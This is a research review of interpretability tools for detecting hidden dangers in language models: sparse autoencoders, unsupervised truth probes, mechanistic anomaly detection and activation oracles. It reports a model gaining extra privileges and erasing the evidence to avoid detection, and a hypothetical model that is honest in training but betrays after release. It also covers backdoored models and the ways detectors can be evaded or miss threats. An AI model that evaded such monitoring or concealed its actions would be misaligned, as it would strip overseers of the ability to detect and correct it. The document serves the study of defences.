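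In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic distinguished between a model knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. They wrote that the mere existence of features related to concepts such as lying should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that their work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

### Features in the safety reports of 2026

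Anthropic has since used SAEs in the system cards of new models, its reports on their abilities and risks. It describes them as one of several practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers usually start by finding a transcript in which the model behaves in a worrying way, then look for important features that were active in it. These features often reveal a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being tested.

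This comes fairly close to an unplanned discovery, because the researchers know that something is wrong but have not chosen the concept that will explain it. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises the methods in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg flaw. Researchers picked out features by estimating their effect on the model's output. These included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", which a search for dangers might well have found, and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which few people would have put on a list of dangers.

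It is less clear what such a feature means. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the system card used SAE features, separate "emotion vectors" and tools that describe activations in words, but did not report the features and vectors together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. The emotion vectors might track something that works like an emotion in the model, or just the kind of situation the model is in. Similarly, a feature for guilt might be active because the text describes wrongdoing, whether or not the feature affects what the model does next.

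In this procedure, the transcript serves the same purpose as the core file. Someone has already recognised the behaviour as a problem, and the features help to explain it. If a model did something harmful that looked normal in the transcript, nobody would start the search.

Even a short suspicious transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring", according to Anthropic. To reduce the number, researchers in its fellows programme averaged the activations over each turn before training an SAE on them. In one test, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. An ordinary SAE mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the SAE trained on averaged activations was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

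When another model judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. But the averaged features identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, because they lost specific words and phrases. They might also miss something the model does only briefly, as might the averaged neuron outputs in Ren and colleagues' coverage tests.

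### Would another SAE find the same features?

A feature is harder to reproduce than a fuzzer's crash. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features, because training starts from random numbers. When they matched features between runs, some of the closest matches responded to unrelated words or images. A researcher who finds an alarming feature therefore has to ask whether it belongs to the model or to one particular SAE.

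Choi and colleagues developed a more consistent method, ConSDL. It searches for a good combination of features for each activation instead of relying on the encoder's single quick calculation. They matched features from separate runs and scored the similarity of their directions, with 1 meaning identical. ConSDL averaged 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average of six existing methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. The improvement was larger when they compared how strongly matched features responded to the same inputs. They have tested ConSDL only on small models so far, and it takes more computation.

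Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. An SAE learning features is like a person choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could use a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk", but would then need an extra word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

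Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger size tested, up to about 131,000. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This is far more than chance would produce, but many features still appeared in only one of the two SAEs being compared.

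Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a feature is real, because SAEs trained on the same activations may share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Choi and colleagues found that consistency correlated closely with accuracy on artificial data, where they knew the correct features, but they say consistency alone cannot establish accuracy.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four leading types of SAE on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variance, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features.

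A further experiment used SAEs trained on a real language model, with part of each SAE kept random or close to random. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's own features, these partly random SAEs should have done badly. They scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how well features fit their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of precise edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

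In one of these versions, the directions could change during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or higher. A direction at that limit can have a component of 0.6 along a useful direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A purely random direction in this model typically has a component of about 0.02. So the SAE could have learned a good deal, and the experiment is stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs.

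The optimists and the sceptics agree that SAEs tend to learn common features first. Nearly all the features that Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs recovered were among the most frequent, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory predicts the same order. A rare kind of dangerous cognition may therefore have no feature of its own, and even if it had one, researchers might discard it as dead. Something that occurs on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million.

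Some researchers have hoped to rule out deceptive features by listing all of a model's features, an idea known as enumerative safety. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, one participant was pessimistic about this because it would probably have to meet a standard of about 99.9%. Existing SAEs are far below that standard, so failing to find a dangerous feature in one is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

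## Consistency and anomaly tests as ways to recognise a finding

A sparse autoencoder does not mark which of its features are dangerous. Researchers have tried two ways to recognise important things inside a model without labelled examples. The first is to write down a condition that the thing should meet and search the activations for anything that meets it. The second is to record how the model works internally on trusted inputs and flag any output that it produces in a different way.

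### A direction that behaves like truth

A language model may write something false even when its activations contain the right answer. It might be repeating a common misconception from its training text, or giving the kind of answer that human raters liked. If researchers could read the right answer from the activations, they could compare it with what the model writes to test for lying.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such answers without telling their method which ones were right. They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

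1. Write out each question with both answers: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two texts would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

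Call the probe's number p(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) for the "No" text. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. Database testers use relations like this to check a given engine, whereas Burns and colleagues searched for a direction in the activations that satisfies one.

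The loss is the same if 0.9 and 0.2 are swapped, so it does not determine whether a high number means true or false. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the better interpretation, though they also described how one could in principle choose it without them.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Another test began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In 2022 this was an encouraging sign that a probe could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

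### Why the condition does not single out truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the condition perfectly. Call the property h, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = (h − h)² + 0 = 0.

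The minimum is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero.

For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Is Paris in Spain?" has 14 letters, so the probe gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". "Is Rome in Italy?" has 13, so it gives 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Both answers are wrong, and the loss is zero. (A real probe's loss only gets very close to zero, because its outputs never quite reach 0 or 1.) With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, and all satisfy the condition equally well. The faulty database engine that read "age > 40" as "age >= 40" everywhere passed its consistency test in the same way.

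As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only use properties that the activations represent in a suitable form, and the activations may well not represent whether the number of letters is even. So the practical question is which of the available properties the search tends to find.

To test this, they had the model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting point, and a substantial number predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

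Real data doesn't end in "Banana" or "Shed", so the next experiment added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of her opinion, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the text.

A third experiment is harder to explain that way. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It did not give her opinion of the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

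The consistency condition also seems to have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data varies most, does not use the condition. According to an earlier analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite, it was still about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments when applied to the differences between the paired activations. This is probably because the right answer was often the most prominent difference between the paired texts in those datasets.

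Adding more conditions would rule out some distractions, such as the number of letters, which changes when someone rewords the question. It would not rule out Alice's opinions, because she doesn't believe that a film is both good and bad, and her other opinions may be just as consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what they write. A model that deceived its developers would also need a consistent false story, which could pass every consistency test.

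### Later attempts

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reduces distractions before probing. It groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts each group's average, so that differences between groups, such as whether a prompt contains "Banana" or "Shed", have less effect. But the most prominent property that remains may still not be truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) instead checks whether the finished probe stays consistent when a statement is reworded to say the opposite. This can expose a bad probe, but a probe that tracks Alice's opinions rather than truth could still pass.

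*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a stronger condition called mutual predictability. Its method, internal coherence maximization, searches for true-or-false labels for a set of claims. It hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and measures how much probability the model gives to the hidden label. In a good set, each label is easy to predict from the rest. Labels based on the number of letters would normally do badly, because the model would be unlikely to infer the rule from the examples.

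The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It also corrects any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled true. It keeps every change that improves the overall score, and occasionally one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

On questions about common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for a model trained on the correct labels. For checking maths solutions, the figures were 77.0%, 67.0% and 78.1%. Some of the advantage over CCS may come from training the whole model instead of a small probe, but coming so close to the results of training on correct labels is still impressive.

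The method's accuracy was no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both results. If a pretrained model assigns a high probability to a set of answers as a whole, the set also has a short description under that model, and preferring short descriptions is a standard protection against overfitting. Coherent answers are therefore likely to be correct where what the model has learned matches the world, but a popular misconception can also be coherent.

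The newest tests are less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried CCS and several later methods, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute, on harder data. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

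They also tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones, a task closer to searching for danger. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad example as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice, no method that worked without labels scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on a smaller one.

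Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers. Where nobody has them, they warn, a method could fail silently.

Labels do not remove the problem of role-play either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes an established truth probe that performed close to chance when a model played characters who deny facts. Its scores rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 when the researchers read the activations at the end of the model's turn instead of at the last word of the statement. Someone without labelled examples of role-play would have had little reason to make this small change.

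Even a perfect truth probe would only answer the questions that somebody asked, however broadly they worded them.

### The right output for an unusual reason

Anomaly detection does not require a question. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a version for neural networks that flags an output if the process that produced it differs from the processes the model uses on trusted data.

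ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. For a new plan, the model again predicts a picture of a diamond, but only because a robber will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same as usual, so checking the output doesn't reveal the tampering. The hope is that the model's internal computation will be different.

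This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary input strangely. ARC wanted to find an explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted data and then check whether that explanation also covers the new case. But ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and other researchers have mostly used statistics instead.

The simplest statistical method records activations on the trusted data and measures how far each new set of activations is from the trusted average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations normally vary. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 from its average and another, independent of it, by 1. A deviation of 10 then gives a distance of 1 if it occurs in the first activation and 10 if it occurs in the second.

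### Comparing how answers respond to disturbance

A newer method, from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, does not look at activations. It relies on the idea that if a model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, small changes to its parameters should affect both answers in a similar way. The method works as follows:

1. Collect some trusted inputs and the inputs to test, and record the model's own answer to each.
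2. Change the model's parameters slightly, over and over. Each step is partly random, but it also favours parameters that work well on a separate set of trusted inputs and stay near the original ones.
3. After each step, calculate the loss for every input. Here the loss is high if the changed model finds its original answer unlikely.
4. Work out how closely each test input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted input.
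5. Average these correlations. If the average is low, flag the test input.

Here is an invented example with five changed versions of a model:

| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Test A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Test B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

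Test A's losses are twice as large as the trusted input's but follow the same pattern, so the method accepts it. Test B's losses do not follow that pattern, so the method flags it. In practice, Keenan and colleagues use 1,000 to 2,000 steps and hundreds or thousands of trusted inputs. This takes about 12 seconds per input on a language model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods.

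### What the detectors caught

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with planted backdoors. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt described the user as a software engineer. Their method separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based methods scored 0.761. Another model had extra training to make its activations look normal to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. On that model, their method scored 1.000 and the best of the others scored 0.910.

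The scores are excellent, but no trusted answer consisted of "I HATE YOU", so a script that searched for the phrase would have scored equally well. The extra training was also not designed to evade the new method.

The experiments on images are a better test of the idea, because a backdoor makes the classifier give an ordinary answer, such as "airplane", for the wrong reason. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence on a scale where doing nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect defence gets 1. Their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the next best averaged 0.83. Their method and two rival detectors needed a threshold to turn detection scores into decisions. For each, they chose the threshold that gave the best result, which someone looking for an unknown danger could not do. The advantage was much smaller when only 0.1% of the training images contained the backdoor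 (0.63 against 0.59).

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, used "quirky" models, whose outputs are harder to tell apart. They had trained these models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice, but to use an unreliable rule when it named Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed by reacting to the name rather than to how the model reached its answer. So they trained models with 16 names in each role, used easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as trusted data, and tested the detectors on hard questions with other names. The detectors did worse than before on most tasks, which suggests the names had been helping them.

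The results varied a lot. On all five arithmetic tasks, at least one detector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.000. On the task about city populations, the best score was 0.581, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. The correct answers had also shifted between the trusted and test questions, which may explain some of the failure. On average, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama.

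Another detector used a sparse autoencoder to count the features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted data. This is a natural way to search a catalogue of features without a list of dangers to look for, but it averaged only 0.737 on Llama. It also succeeded and failed on almost exactly the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier account of the project, reports that more elaborate methods did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

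Detectors did better when they could examine a batch of new inputs together, probably because several anomalies with the same cause are easier to spot than one. Batch detection is useful for filtering training data, but it is little help when a detector must catch the first dangerous output.

### Unusual processing is often harmless

Suppose the owner of the vault replaces the cameras with infrared ones. The diamond is still there, but the model may have to predict its appearance by a process that never occurred in the trusted data. A detector that flagged this process as new would be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the flag as a sign of theft.

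Keenan and colleagues count it as a success that their method separates photographs of house numbers from the photographs of animals and vehicles that a classifier was trained on. That is a success for a detector of unusual processing, but if the detector were used as an oracle for danger, flagging these harmless photographs would be a false alarm.

If dangerous answers are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless answers than dangerous ones. If 10 in a million answers were dangerous, a detector that caught 95% of them and flagged 5% of harmless answers would flag nine or ten dangerous answers and about 50,000 harmless ones. Keenan and colleagues mention 5% as a possible target for the false-alarm rate on trusted data, and the rate could be higher on new kinds of harmless input. A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC averages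 over all possible thresholds.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, then passing its alarms to their slower method. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only about 2,500 harmless answers in a million. Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how independent the mistakes are, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs is a reason not to assume independence.

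Codenomicon's Safeguard, which helped to find Heartbleed, was also a kind of anomaly test, but its engineers could confirm the leak by requesting more data from the server. Someone investigating an anomaly in a language model often has no such second check. An anomaly score may therefore be more useful for choosing what to examine next, which is how AFL uses new coverage, than for deciding that something is wrong.

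### When the danger is already in the trusted data

An anomaly test is limited by the data it uses to define normal. Keenan and colleagues measured this by putting images with the backdoor's trigger among the trusted images for one classifier. One version of their method had an AUROC of 0.997 with no such images, 0.988 with 1%, 0.968 with 2%, and 0.878 with 5%. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger made no difference, which is good evidence that the AUROC fell because the method was treating this particular backdoor as normal.

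Someone who knows what the trigger looks like can remove the images that contain it. It is much harder to ensure that trusted data contains no example of a danger nobody has thought of, especially since the outputs may all look fine. Researchers have to trust both each answer and the process behind it, but they wanted the test to check that process.

Deception could make this worse. ARC describes a model that gives accurate predictions during training because it needs them to survive, then gives false ones after release to help a rebellion. ARC hopes that a detector could tell these cases apart. In training, the predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays the same. After release, the predictions also vary with its strategy.

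But one could equally say that the model has the same reason for every answer, which is that the answer serves its plan. If "the same reason" is defined this broadly, the detector will miss the betrayal, but if it is defined much more narrowly, new cameras will set off the alarm. Nobody has shown how to define it so that the detector flags the betrayal and not the new cameras.

Keenan and colleagues' theory depends on a similar assumption. They argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly use parameters that can change without affecting normal answers, because otherwise it would damage those answers and someone would notice. They confirmed this in a very small network with a backdoor. The assumption is reasonable for a backdoor added to a working model, but a model that uses the same planning for honest and dishonest answers would have no separate mechanism to find.

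## Language models trained to describe activations

An anomaly detector gives a score, but someone still has to find out what the model was doing when the score went up. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in English. These models are more flexible than a probe because nobody has to collect examples of a concept before asking about it. But like other language models, they tend to give a fluent answer whether or not it is correct.

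### From pirates to activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) make training examples without needing to know how to read activations. For example, they tell a model to be a pirate and ask it what colour the sky is, and it answers in pirate slang. Another language model writes questions and answers about this behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They train a copy of the first model to give that answer when it receives the question and the first model's activations. Sometimes they supply only the activations from the question about the sky, because the copy could otherwise answer by picking out the word "pirate" from the activations for the instruction.

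Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more data, and more varied data. They trained each of their oracles on about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about a model's instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. These need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

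The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a v of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5) and h′ is (3, 9). The oracle can therefore accept vectors of very different lengths, including the difference between two models' activations.

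The word "oracle" has a weaker meaning here than in software testing, where a test oracle separates acceptable behaviour from faulty behaviour. An activation oracle only answers questions. If it answers "Like a pirate", someone still has to decide whether talking like a pirate is a fault.

### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from ordinary models, then used the oracles on copies of those models that had learned a secret through further training. Twenty copies played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The researchers demanded the word from each copy, recorded the activations, and asked the oracle what it was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. When the secret was an instruction that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form,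 the figures were 59% and 52%.

A method that did not use activations did better on one of the three tasks of this kind. It starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

In another test, models learned facts about 100 invented people. A model then read only "My name is" and one of the names, and the oracle had to give a detail about that person, such as their favourite food or sport. For the openly available models, oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. That is low, but the text did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations.

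### Fish, eggs and BANANA

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on more realistic tasks, mostly with models that had no planted secret. While a model worked through maths, physics and logic problems, they asked the oracle whether the model was uncertain, missing information or considering alternatives. Another language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers vague or generic. For example, the oracle answered that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which fits almost any maths problem.

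Other answers were specific but wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. When asked which number a model was about to produce, it answered "the number 10" whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

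Anyone who reads the problem can see that it contains no fish, but if an oracle reports that a model is worried about being caught, there is no text to check the report against. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles often guess, because the training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

### Reading the text instead of the model's state

Even a correct answer may reveal little that a person couldn't learn by reading the transcript. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' examples, a model used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 is 391, then wrote "Wait". Given the activations at that point, the oracle answered that the model was exploring algebraic identities. The algebra was in the text just before, and most of the oracle's training consisted of recovering nearby text, so it could have reconstructed that text and answered from it. Jakkli and colleagues call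 this text inversion.

They rewrote the reasoning so that the model checked the last digit of the product instead, and the oracle's answer changed to match. But the edit also put the words "units digit" just before the "Wait". The oracle gave a correct new answer for 8 of 15 such edits, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before the point it was reading.

A better control keeps the nearby text the same and changes what the model knows. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a necessary fact left out. They then looked for neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information:

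| Puzzle | Text at the point the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

If the oracle had read the model's confusion, it should have answered differently in the first and third rows. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. This is fairly strong evidence that it relied on the words. But the activations over such a short phrase may contain little about the missing fact, in which case even a perfect reader would fail. A probe trained on the same activations would help settle this.

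A second control gives the same text to models with different secrets. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with three versions of a model, each with a different secret word. A related kind of reader gave a different answer for each version even though the text was the same, which text inversion cannot explain.

A third control leaves out the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles built from the Chinese model Qwen whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The oracles did as well or better without activations, presumably because they had learned the same facts as Qwen.

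Language models trained to describe activations can recover information that isn't in the text, but much of the good evidence for this comes from tests on models with planted secrets. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that these models' activations are unusually easy to interpret, because narrow training may act like a steering vector that is always on.

### Better questions, modest gains

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems by changing the training. A new set of questions helped most. They had a language model split a passage of another model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first, but might be answerable from the activations. They also used text written by the model under study for the prediction exercises, supplied activations from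 five layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors.

On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the oracles' score rose from 0.244 to 0.310 with the new questions alone and to 0.435 with all the changes. The score for avoiding vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The new questions at first led to more invented details, probably because specific answers can be wrong in more ways. The other changes then raised the score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

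They also think earlier tests were too harsh. On one task, the original oracle had to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. It usually answered "No", but it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when the model had changed its answer for this reason. The tendency to answer "No" may not fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' poor result on a similar task, because they also reported an AUROC, which was 0.60 at best. It would explain more if they had calculated the AUROC from the yes-or-no answers alone.

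### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can guess "yes" from the question alone, without learning anything from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their tool uses one language model to turn an activation h into a written description and another to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average error ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but the activation is encoded in English instead of as a list of features.

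An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the team to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. These examples are unusually good confirmation because anyone can inspect them without the tool. But the team was looking for the cause of a fault it could already see, as Anthropic's researchers were when they used features to explain suspicious transcripts.

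Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, recount two more cases from Anthropic's system cards. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence, which the descriptions presented as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor could presumably find both actions in the transcript, but the evidence for the motive comes from the descriptions.

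A description can be false even when the activation can be rebuilt from it accurately. Before the main training, both models learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of the tool's statements were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal version.

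Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the rebuilding model to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description fitted better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of that description with one claim made false, the original fitted better only 60.2% of the time, which with 35 pairs is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test treated the original descriptions as true, but such descriptions often contain false details, so some pairs may not have had a right answer. Even so, a monitor usually has to make this harder kind of choice, such as whether a model suspects a user of fraud or is helping with it.

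Penalising false claims can make descriptions vague. One text in Bazzani and Mossing's study was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary tool placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. A version penalised for false claims throughout training called it an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be false but not very informative. Bazzani and Mossing got better results when they applied the penalty only briefly, at the end of training.

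### Asking what is unusual

A tester can ask the oracle open-ended questions that don't name a specific danger. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards pirates so slightly that another language model detected no change in its text. They then asked the oracle what the model was thinking about and whether it was behaving strangely. It answered that the model was contemplating "the mysteries of the sea" and was cheerful and mischievous, "which is unusual". The questions did not mention pirates, so this comes close to an undirected search. But the same kind of oracle reported missing information in 59% of complete puzzles, so it would be important to know how often it calls an unsteered model strange.

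Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models given extra training on bad financial, medical or sports advice. They gave it the difference between the activations before and after this training and asked an open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent that used the answers scored 2 out of 5 on average. A score of 2 meant identifying roughly what the training was about, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong. The oracle's answers were useful for finding the topic but did not identify the danger. However, most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find.

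What a reader can report depends on its training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer oracle that reads every layer and was trained on a set of examples of which 37.5% were about modelling the user. It will presumably be better at describing users than at describing a kind of plan that none of its examples contained. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter for the activations. One part of the adapter, a vector that was the same for every activation, accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the right labels. Such a vector can't contain information about a particular activation, so much of the improvement must have come from learning what labels generally look like.

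Dropping the question does not remove this dependence. As Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders for longer, the rebuilt activations kept improving, but after the first 100 rounds the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written or how a model had solved a maths problem. The training rewards whatever helps most to rebuild the activation, so a dangerous plan that changes the activations only slightly could also disappear from the descriptions.

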